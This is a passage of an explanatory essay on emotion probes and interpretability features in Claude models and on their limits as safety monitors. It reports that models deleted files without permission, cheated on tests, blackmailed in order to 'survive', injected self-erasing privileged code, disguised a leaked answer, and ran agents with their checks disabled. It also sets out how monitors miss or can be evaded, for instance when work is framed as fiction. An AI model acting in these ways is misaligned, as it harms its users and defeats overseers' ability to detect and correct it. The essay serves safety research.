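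Some evidence suggests that the directions represent a mixture of emotions and situations. The "desperate" direction makes the tokens "bankrupt" and "urgent" more likely. The list of 171 emotion words includes "trapped", "stuck" and "safe", which name circumstances as much as feelings.

A different method, the sparse autoencoder, doesn't start from emotion labels. It learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions, called features, out of many thousands:

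$$h\approx b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i,\qquad \text{with most } f_i=0$$

Here *b* is a constant, *d* is a feature's direction and *f* is how active the feature is. Researchers work out what a feature represents after finding it, for example by reading the texts that activate it most. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) reports that a passage about grief activates features for loss, absence, loneliness and memory, among others, instead of one grief feature. An averaged "grief" direction could therefore blend an event, the loss, with feelings such as loneliness.

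A story's vocabulary alone is also often enough to identify its emotion. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, replaced the model's activations with averages of fixed word vectors, which ignore word order and context. Another model had written the stories, which covered 12 emotions, under the same ban on naming the emotion. On topics held out for testing, the resulting directions identified the right emotion for 41% to 51% of stories, compared with 8.3% for guessing. A story about a man facing arrest contains many words that tend to appear near "desperate", even if "desperate" itself never appears.

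So decoding an emotion from such stories doesn't show whether a model represents the feeling, the situation or the vocabulary that goes with both. Barenholtz notes that this comparison can't address the steering results or the Tylenol test, where the wording hardly changes.

Two of the earlier results point to opposite answers. In the Tylenol test, the "terrified" reading rose on the cheerful words of a user who had taken an overdose. Sofroniew and colleagues describe this as the model's assessment of the situation, which is close to Peiris's view. The emotion deflection vectors favour the hypothesis that the directions stand for emotions. They came from dialogues in which a character's situation implied an emotion that the character didn't show. If the ordinary "desperate" direction mostly represented the situation, it should also have been prominent in those dialogues, and the two kinds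 of vector should have overlapped, but they were nearly perpendicular. This is only suggestive, because the researchers recorded activations on the character's own lines, where the model may not have been representing the situation.

### Pleasant emotions and destructive actions

The most surprising results from Mythos Preview concern destructive actions. Anthropic collected real transcripts from its employees' use of Claude Code, a programming tool, in which the model had done something hard to reverse without permission. It had deleted files that the user hadn't asked it to delete, for example, or overwritten another developer's work. The researchers cut each transcript just before the destructive action and had the model continue from there repeatedly, while they steered it with different vectors. They measured each vector's effect as

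$$\Delta=P(\text{destructive}\mid +v)-P(\text{destructive}\mid -v)$$

and did the same for the chance that the model stopped to think first. Three groups of vectors had reliable effects.

| Vectors | Stopping to think | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
| Unpleasant emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Personality traits: "perfectionist", "cautious", "analytical" | More | Fewer |

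Δ compares adding a vector with subtracting it, so it doesn't show which of the two had the larger effect. The researchers also started from a large set of vectors and describe the groups that had an effect, so other emotions may have had little or none.

Readings from unsteered transcripts showed the same pattern. Readings for pleasant emotions were higher, and those for unpleasant emotions lower, just before a destructive action than just before a harmless continuation in a similar transcript. But the model stopped to think in all of the harmless continuations, so the readings may predict whether it will think rather than which action it would take without thinking.

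In Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding the "calm" vector reduced both cheating and blackmail. In Mythos Preview, adding the vectors for the similar emotions "peaceful" and "relaxed" increased destructive actions. The models, vectors and tasks all differ, so the second result isn't a clean reversal of the first, but it is a good reason not to treat calm as a general safeguard. The Mythos Preview result also counts against the earlier guess that "calm" makes a model less inclined to take drastic actions, because destructive actions such as deleting someone's files are fairly drastic.

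Anthropic suggests that pleasant emotions push the model to act at once, while unpleasant ones push it to stop and think. If so, the effect on thinking might be stable even though its consequences vary. In the destructive transcripts, thinking made the model notice the risk. In an impossible programming task, thinking longer could help a model find the shortcut. With "desperate" added, Claude Sonnet 4.5 decided to look at the tests more carefully and so noticed that a formula would pass them. Researchers could check this explanation by measuring how much the model thinks in both kinds of task.

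Peiris points out that paranoia, an emotion, and perfectionism, a personality trait, have the same effect, and suggests that both put the model in a careful, risk-aware context. That may be right, but two causes can have the same effect without sharing a representation, just as fear and prudence can both make people look twice before crossing a road.

### Desperation when a task can't be done

Anthropic also tracked emotion readings during two long tasks that the model failed. In one, the model had to prove an algebraic inequality that can't be proved. The "desperate" reading rose as the model's attempts failed, then fell when the model settled for a trivial case with the free variables set to zero. The model reworked this version 56 times, and the reading spiked again when it briefly doubted that the approach would work. Near the end, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings rose as the model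 confidently presented an incorrect proof.

In the other, a tool the model needed returned no output. "Frustrated" peaked early, while "desperate" built up gradually over 847 attempts. "Sorry" rose as the model drafted and redrafted an apology for being unable to answer.

Anthropic reports that the desperation reading rose as the model kept failing, then dropped when the model hacked the test. Neither of these transcripts quite shows that pattern, because one ends with a bad proof and the other with an apology. The clearest published example is still the list-summing task in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the reading fell once the workaround had passed the tests.

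Peiris interprets the proof transcript as a series of situations. The model has no viable path, then finds one, then sees it threatened, and finally presents finished work. On this view, the readings change because the situation changes, and rising satisfaction over a wrong proof is a problem for the functional emotions hypothesis because the model has achieved nothing.

That argument is weak because emotions respond to what people believe about their situation, and people are often satisfied with wrong answers. Both hypotheses therefore predict much the same curve. It is also natural to treat the judgement that there is no way out as part of desperation. If so, a representation of being out of options is a component of the emotion rather than an alternative to it, and the dispute is over whether the other components affect behaviour.

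An experiment on preferences supports the situational interpretation more strongly. Anthropic had Mythos Preview choose repeatedly between pairs from a set of 3,600 tasks and recorded emotion readings just before it began to answer each task. When it chose the task that seemed most helpful, the "desperate" reading had the strongest positive correlation with its choices, at 0.48, probably because help matters most to people in trouble. One task in the set came from a small business owner who had missed a loan deadline while in hospital. A high "desperate" reading can therefore reflect someone's urgent need for help without indicating that the model is about to cheat.

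When the models picked the task they would rather do, arousal predicted their choices better than valence. Across four Claude models, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.43 for arousal and from −0.14 to 0.22 for valence. Anthropic takes this to mean that the models are more engaged by the tasks they prefer, but not necessarily more positive about them.

### Concealment without emotion readings

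In two episodes, earlier versions of Mythos Preview tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic hasn't seen this behaviour in the final version. In one episode, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it injected code into a configuration file that ran with higher privileges, and designed the code to disable itself afterwards. In the other, the model accidentally found the answer to its task in a search. It submitted that answer without saying where it came from, and widened the confidence interval so that the result wouldn't look suspicious.

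The researchers analysed both episodes with sparse autoencoder features and an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe activations in words. Features for strategic manipulation were active in both episodes, and a feature for avoiding suspicion was active while the model widened the interval. For one step, the verbalizer produced the description "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic reports no emotion readings for either episode.

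| Episodes | Emotion directions | Sparse autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions | Readings and steering | Reported |
| Failing tasks | Readings over time | Not reported |
| Concealment | Not reported | Reported |

Peiris sees these gaps as the main obstacle to telling the hypotheses apart. If the emotion probes showed no change while the model hid evidence of what it had done, they would miss some of the behaviour that matters most for safety.

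However, the two tools don't divide neatly into one for emotions and one for situations. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested mounting excitement while the model was building its exploit. In another episode, a feature that Anthropic labels "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active when the model, which had no tool for deleting files, decided to empty them instead. That feature looks emotional, even though the method that found it started without emotion labels.

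### Did steering change the tone or the outcome?

Steering should help distinguish a cause from something that only accompanies it, but Peiris describes the key result in two incompatible ways. In one passage, Peiris writes that adding the "desperate" direction increased cheating while the text showed no desperation, and in a later one that it changed the tone but not the outcome.

The earlier description matches the list-task experiment, where adding "desperate" changed the outcome but not the tone. This matters because the later passage supports a warning that steering toward calm might only change how a model sounds. Steering toward calm changed more than the tone in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the results from Mythos Preview suggest a different worry, that it could make behaviour worse in some tasks.

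The experiment also rules out the strongest version of the situational hypothesis, at least for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that version, the situation causes both the desperation reading and the cheating, and neither affects the other. Changing the reading directly should then not have affected the cheating, as in Woodward's example of two effects with a common cause. A weaker version remains possible, in which the "desperate" vector affects cheating because it overlaps with a direction for being out of options. Adding the whole vector doesn't show which part of it matters.

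Peiris also argues that if desperation drove the cheating, the text should have sounded desperate. But in the blackmail test, the same vector made the model's reasoning frantic, and the model concluded that a threat was its "only chance to survive". Whether the emotion shows in the text evidently depends on the task, and neither hypothesis predicts when it will.

### Could any result count against either hypothesis?

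Frustration made destructive actions rarer, while desperation seems to encourage cheating. Peiris sees a tension between these results because both emotions are unpleasant. But different unpleasant emotions could plausibly have different effects, and Sofroniew and colleagues had already concluded from the "happy" and "sad" results that valence alone doesn't drive blackmail.

Peiris objects that this reply makes the functional emotions hypothesis hard to falsify, because researchers could give each emotion whatever effect they had just observed. That is a fair criticism of explanations made afterwards, but researchers can also use the hypothesis to make predictions that could fail. For example, they could write down in advance that "frustrated" makes the model stop and think and that "desperate" makes it more willing to break rules, then test both vectors on new tasks. If the effects changed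 with no discernible pattern, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

The situational hypothesis also has to predict what a model will do. Peiris says that it requires only one mechanism, in which the model completes the pattern that fits the situation. But each episode gets its own description, such as an agent with narrowing options or an agent managing a known violation, and someone chose those descriptions after seeing what the model did. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to measure the situation before the model acts and say which behaviour should follow.

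Situational features can also have unstable effects, so replacing emotion directions with them wouldn't necessarily produce more stable causes. In one transcript, Mythos Preview searched for login credentials it hadn't been given. Anthropic steered it with a feature for "unsafe and risky code", and the searching became less frequent whether they added or subtracted the feature. Adding it made the model refuse, while subtracting it made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, adding a moderate amount increased the bad behaviour and adding more reduced it. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both a risky action and disapproval of it. They also found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training.

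### Running both tools on the same episodes

Peiris proposes filling the gaps in the table, starting with emotion probes on the concealment episodes. Flat emotion readings alongside active concealment features would show that emotion probes miss something important. They wouldn't decide between the hypotheses, because concealment might have little to do with emotion even if desperation does drive cheating. High emotion readings wouldn't decide between them either, because they could still be tracking the situation.

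Peiris also expects that if the functional emotions hypothesis is true, the emotion readings would persist from building the exploit to hiding it. That doesn't follow, because the readings mostly reflect the current passage. Under either hypothesis, excitement could fade once the exploit worked.

The proposal to run sparse autoencoder features on the failing tasks has a similar problem. If features for cheating became active before the desperation reading rose, Peiris would conclude that desperation isn't the cause. But those features could become active when the model first represents a shortcut, and desperation could still cause it to take the shortcut later.

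Peiris also suggests measuring how close the concealment features lie to the emotion directions. For the "unsafe and risky code" feature, the ten closest emotions were all unpleasant and high in arousal, but even the closest had a cosine of only 0.13, so that direction accounts for about 1.7% (0.13²) of the feature's squared length. A better measure would be the share that lies in the space spanned by all 171 directions, calculated as in the empathy study.

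Anthropic has already combined the two tools in part of its testing, on Mythos Preview's answers to questions about its own circumstances. Some answers with high readings for unpleasant emotions also activated features for fake smiles and hidden struggle. These features activated around phrases such as "performing contentment", so they may only have reflected the text's subject.

It is unclear whether Anthropic has since run the test on concealment. Anthropic's card for the later model Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model still sometimes takes destructive actions, and that interpretability work indicates the model is aware that these actions cross a line. According to the online review *fable and mythos model welfare*, Anthropic used emotion probes on Mythos 5, and the probes gave happier readings when a question was introduced as coming from the company's model welfare team. Neither result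 involves emotion readings during concealment.

An experiment aimed directly at the two hypotheses would vary the feeling and the situation separately. Researchers could write stories about people who are desperate or calm (D or C) and who have no options or several (0 or 1). A patient might calmly accept that no treatment will help, while a traveller is frantic about missing a train even though another leaves in ten minutes. With *m* as the average activation for each kind of story, the two directions are

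$$v_{\text{feeling}}=\tfrac12\left[(m_{D0}-m_{C0})+(m_{D1}-m_{C1})\right]$$

$$v_{\text{situation}}=\tfrac12\left[(m_{D0}-m_{D1})+(m_{C0}-m_{C1})\right]$$

The researchers could then add each direction at the same strength during the impossible programming tasks. If only the situation direction increased cheating, Peiris would be right about those tasks, and the "desperate" label would be misleading. If only the feeling direction did, being out of options would matter mainly because it usually makes people desperate. If both did, the original vector would combine two causes, and its effect could vary across tasks with the balance between them.

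## What does context dependence mean for monitoring a model?

Someone who only wants a warning needs to know whether the reading on the "desperate" direction rises when a model is about to misbehave. They may not care whether the direction stands for a feeling or for being out of options. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring models with their probes in real time, so that a strong reading for an emotion such as desperation or anger could trigger closer scrutiny of the model's output, human review, or an intervention to calm its internal state.

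A reading of an emotion direction only needs to predict bad behaviour to be a useful trigger for closer scrutiny or human review. If the reading triggers steering to calm the model, the steering must also have the intended effect in the situation that set off the alarm. A change of context can make either the prediction or the steering fail while the other still works.

### Predicting behaviour and changing it

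A "desperate" reading could be a useful warning of cheating without helping to cause it, just as a falling barometer can warn of a storm. But if the reading rose whenever the model was failing at a task, it would give false alarms on tasks that offered no way to cheat.

A direction can also have a stable effect on a behaviour and still be of little use for detecting it. Suppose that adding 0.05 of the "desperate" direction triples the odds of cheating in every task, but that readings normally differ between transcripts by only 0.005. A difference of that size would multiply the odds by 3^0.1, or about 1.12. A model that cheats 5% of the time at a typical reading would then cheat about 5.5% of the time at a reading 0.005 higher, which is far too small a difference to identify the transcripts in which it cheats.

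The automatic calming response is the riskiest of the three because it depends on both properties. Adding "calm" or a similar emotion made cheating and blackmail rarer in one Claude model but destructive actions more common in another. A person who reviews a false alarm loses some time, but a system that responds to one by steering could cause bad behaviour in a conversation that was going well.

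### False alarms when bad behaviour is rare

Even a probe that worked equally well in every setting would produce mostly false alarms if bad behaviour were rare. Suppose that a monitor gives each transcript one score. Scores for harmless transcripts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the alarm goes off above 2, so about 2.3% of harmless transcripts trigger it. Scores for bad transcripts have the same spread but a mean of 2.84, so the alarm catches 80% of them. In a million transcripts, 100 of them bad, we should expect

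$$\text{true alarms}=100\times 0.80=80,\qquad \text{false alarms}=999{,}900\times 0.02275\approx 22{,}750$$

Only about one alarm in 285 is real. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each would need about 1,900 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, to find the 80 bad transcripts.

Raising the threshold reduces the number of false alarms but misses more bad transcripts:

| Alarm threshold | False alarms | Bad transcripts caught (of 100) |
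|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22,750 | 80 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 44 |
| 4 | 32 | 12 |

One bad transcript in 10,000 is a realistic figure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that monitoring of the company's internal use caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. In very rare cases, the model also launched other agents with their permission checks switched off. Together, these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The true rate could be higher, since this figure includes only the cases that monitoring caught.

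A false-alarm rate of 2.3% is tolerable if responding to each alarm takes little work. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it tuned the safeguards against misuse to be cautious, knowing that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that these safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. When they do, a slightly less capable model answers the user, and nobody has to read the transcript. An emotion alarm could likewise trigger a second automatic check, and a person would read only what that check also flags.

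The alarm is also more useful where bad behaviour is common. Suppose a company uses it only on programming tasks that the model keeps failing, and the model cheats on 5% of them. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 65% of alarms would be real. But failing may raise the "desperate" reading even when the model stays honest. If this raised the false-alarm rate to 16% and left detection at 80%, only about 21% of alarms would be real.

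### From tokens to a single score

The example gives each transcript one score, but a probe gives a reading for every token. A monitor could use the highest reading, since the directions mostly follow the current passage and a dangerous moment may be brief, but it would then need a much stricter threshold. If each token had an independent 2.3% chance of exceeding the threshold, a 100-token reply would set off a false alarm 90% of the time. To keep the false alarm rate at 2.3% for a 1,000-token reply, the threshold would have to be about 4.1 standard deviations above the mean reading for a token. Readings on neighbouring tokens are related, so the exact figure would differ, but long replies would still trigger more false alarms than short ones at the same threshold.

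Averaging over the reply avoids that problem but can hide a short peak. A reading that rises by 5 for 10 tokens raises the average over 1,000 tokens by only 0.05. The length of a transcript is therefore also part of the context that affects what a score means.

### When the setting changes the score

Now suppose that fiction writing raises the scores of harmless transcripts by 1 because the characters have strong emotions. The false-alarm rate for fiction rises from 2.3% to about 16%. If a tenth of all transcripts are fiction, those transcripts produce about 15,900 false alarms, and the total rises from 22,750 to about 36,300.

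Something like this probably happens in practice. Sofroniew and colleagues ran some of their probes over transcripts from Claude Sonnet 4.5's training and looked at the transcripts with the strongest readings, the ones that would set off an alarm. Most of these readings came from passages where the task called for emotional writing, such as playing a character, or where the model was reading about a happy or distressing situation.

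Many of the examples were harmless even when the readings seemed to reflect the assistant's own response. "Angry" was active while the model refused to help design features that would exploit children, so an alarm based on anger would have flagged good behaviour. "Panicked" was active when the model counted 21 customers in a document that gave a total of 20. "Hysterical" was active as the model counted the words in an image again and announced its "FINAL" answer more than once. The researchers picked out interesting examples, so we can't calculate a false-alarm rate from them.

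A monitor could score only the text that the model writes and ignore the text it reads. That would remove many false alarms caused by distressing documents, but it wouldn't help with those caused by role-play or refusals.

Missed detections are a more serious problem. If bad behaviour in another setting leaves the score at its ordinary level, the alarm catches only 2.3% of bad transcripts there, the same rate at which it flags harmless ones. If half of the 100 bad transcripts come from that setting, the monitor catches about 41 instead of 80. Peiris raises this concern in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, arguing that emotion probes could miss a model that is calmly hiding what it has done.

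If the score reversed, the alarm would go off less often for bad transcripts than for good ones. With a mean of −2.84, fewer than one in a million bad transcripts would exceed the threshold, so a low score would be the warning sign. A single overall detection rate wouldn't show which settings reversed the score.

### Separate thresholds for each setting

The company could raise the threshold for fiction from 2 to 3, which would bring the false-alarm rate back to 2.3%. The alarm would still catch 80% of bad transcripts in fiction if fiction raises their scores by 1 too, but only about 44% if it doesn't. To set the threshold, the company therefore needs examples of bad behaviour in fiction as well as harmless fiction.

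In settings where bad behaviour doesn't change the score, no threshold can separate bad transcripts from harmless ones. A monitor that caught 80% of the bad transcripts would also flag 80% of the harmless ones.

Using separate thresholds also requires a way to identify the setting, and any method will sometimes misidentify it. A user could present a harmful request as a scene from a novel to get the more lenient threshold, and a capable model might present its own work as fiction for the same reason.

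Finding enough examples of misbehaviour takes the most work. With 100 examples, a company could estimate a detection rate of 80% to within about 8 percentage points either way. Doing that for 20 settings would take 2,000 examples. If one in 10,000 ordinary transcripts contained misbehaviour, the company would have to find those examples among 20 million transcripts without relying on the probe. In practice, researchers have to create situations likely to elicit misbehaviour, and the model may behave differently if it detects that they are tests.

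### Training probes on more varied settings

Researchers could instead compute the direction from more varied material, such as stories, programming transcripts and long conversations. Anything specific to one setting should then tend to cancel out.

Training a probe on more varied prompts may not be enough. The factuality probe that Lampinen and colleagues trained this way still reversed in some conversations. They had chosen its layer using the same conversations they tested it on, an advantage a real monitor wouldn't have. The reversals appeared about a third of the way through the model, as soon as a probe could reliably tell true answers from false ones, and continued through the later layers.

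They conclude that it may be misleading to assume a range of readings always corresponds to the same fact about the world. A monitor therefore can't fully rely on a reassuring reading, even from a probe that passed several tests. But their study doesn't show how often an emotion probe would fail in everyday use.

Emotion probes can fail on unfamiliar material too, as most of Reichman and colleagues' probes did on one set of tweets. A company can't foresee every setting, so it should reserve some kinds of transcript entirely for testing. Testing only on random held-out transcripts from the same settings as the training data would overestimate how well a probe works in new ones.

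Another option is to train a probe on the bad behaviour itself. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut the developer didn't intend. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal in real time. For someone who only wants to catch cheating, such a probe seems a better choice than the "desperate" direction, since it doesn't depend on whether the model cheats desperately or calmly.

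The cheating probe would still need testing in new settings. If it were trained on examples of rigged software tests, it might miss a model that copies an answer from the web. An emotion probe might be better at detecting kinds of bad behaviour that nobody has labelled yet, a use Anthropic has suggested for the desperation direction. Researchers could test this by training a cheating probe on programming tasks, then comparing it with the "desperate" probe on blackmail, concealment and destructive actions.

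### Combining several signals

A second monitor can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose that one reads the model's text, flags 1% of harmless transcripts and catches 80% of bad ones. If its mistakes have nothing to do with those of the emotion probe, there are two simple ways to combine them:

| Alarm goes off when | False alarms | Bad transcripts caught (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| The emotion probe reacts | 22,750 | 80 |
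| Both monitors react | about 230 | 64 |
| Either monitor reacts | about 32,500 | 96 |

If an alarm requires both monitors to react, about one alarm in five is real, which makes human review feasible. But this rule would miss a calm model whose text looked suspicious. Raising an alarm when either monitor reacts would catch that model but produce even more false alarms.

These figures depend heavily on the two monitors making unrelated mistakes. Dark fiction might set off both, for example. If the text monitor flagged 30% of the harmless transcripts that had already set off the emotion probe, about 6,800 false alarms would remain instead of 230. Two probes on the same activations are particularly likely to make the same mistakes. A record of what the model did, such as which files it deleted, should be a more independent check.

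### Retesting after each update

Every new version of a model needs new tests, because training can shift the readings, as post-training did in Claude Sonnet 4.5. If an update raised the average score of harmless transcripts by one standard deviation, an unchanged threshold of 2 would give a 16% false-alarm rate, as in the fiction example.

Correcting for such a shift is fairly easy because harmless transcripts are plentiful. It is harder to tell whether the direction still represents the same thing. Researchers would have to compute the direction again in the new version and compare it with the old one. Even if the two match, the bad behaviour may have changed, so they also need to measure the detection rate again.

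This work would recur often. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, version 5.1 in September, and version 5.2 by mid-November. A company could run the same small set of standard tests on every release and continue the slower search for new bad examples between releases.

### Could training teach a model to hide emotions?

If a model's desperation seems dangerous, a developer might train it to sound calm. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that this may leave the internal representation of desperation in place and teach the model to conceal it. They add that this concealment could spread to other kinds of secrecy or dishonesty, since training a model in one narrow bad habit sometimes makes it misbehave more broadly.

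This prediction is plausible, but they don't test it. Part of the problem can arise without any such training. For example, adding the "desperate" direction made Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheat without sounding desperate. A monitor that looked only for emotional language would have missed it.

Suppressing a model's representation of fear or distress might make it fail to recognize a situation that calls for concern, such as the Tylenol overdose. And if developers used a probe's readings as a training target, the model might learn to represent desperation in a way that the probe doesn't pick up. The readings would then fall even if the behaviour didn't change, so it would be safer to keep the probe used for monitoring out of training.

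Researchers could take two copies of a model, train one to avoid emotional language, and give both the impossible programming tasks. They would then compare the copies' language, probe readings and cheating rates. If the trained copy sounded calmer but had similar readings and cheated as often as the other, the training would have hidden the warning signs in the text but left the probe useful. If its readings fell too but it still cheated as often, the probe would also have stopped working as a warning. If emotional language, readings and cheating all fell, the training would have done what the developer wanted, at least on those tasks. To check for wider dishonesty, the researchers would also have to test both copies on tasks that don't involve emotion.

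Sofroniew and colleagues prefer to let models report emotional considerations in their reasoning when relevant. They also suggest including more examples of people handling setbacks well in the text models first learn from. They say they are highly uncertain about all of this.

### What companies do now

Anthropic's published accounts don't describe the emotion alarm in use. The Mythos Preview system card lists emotion probes among the methods for assessing the model's welfare. Anthropic also used emotion directions to investigate destructive actions, but only after the actions had happened.

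Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates two kinds of protection for the company's internal use of its models. Offline monitoring reviews a model's actions afterwards, while blocking measures, such as sandboxes, code reviews and some classifiers, can stop an action before it does damage. Offline monitoring can be slow, but a real-time emotion alarm would have to be accurate enough to justify interrupting work in progress. The company also acknowledges that some misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects.

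Interest in reading activations has grown because what a model writes now reveals less of its thinking. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic had also found that Mythos 5.1 was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks without detection, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

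According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of a model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for making the rebuilt activation close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

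Unlike a single number, a description could distinguish a desperate character in a novel from an assistant that has run out of options, which might help with the false alarms from fiction. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they backed up their main examples with other methods.

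Readings from these tools also have a background error rate. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used them to look for cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that the rate of such readings exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with a noise floor of 4% on transcripts from ordinary use. A 4% background rate is manageable when comparing groups of transcripts, but an alarm with that rate would flag 40,000 of every million ordinary transcripts.

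Anthropic uses a stricter standard in its audit of Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more requires readings that connect an internal state to a specific choice the model makes. The same rule would suit emotion readings because it would exclude desperation with no apparent connection to what the model does next. But applying it takes far more work than comparing a number with a threshold, so it would be better for reviewing alarms than for raising them.

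By that standard, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a choice, in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A company that uses such tests to set its alarm thresholds therefore can't assume that those thresholds will catch the same share of bad behaviour in ordinary use. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute also describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.
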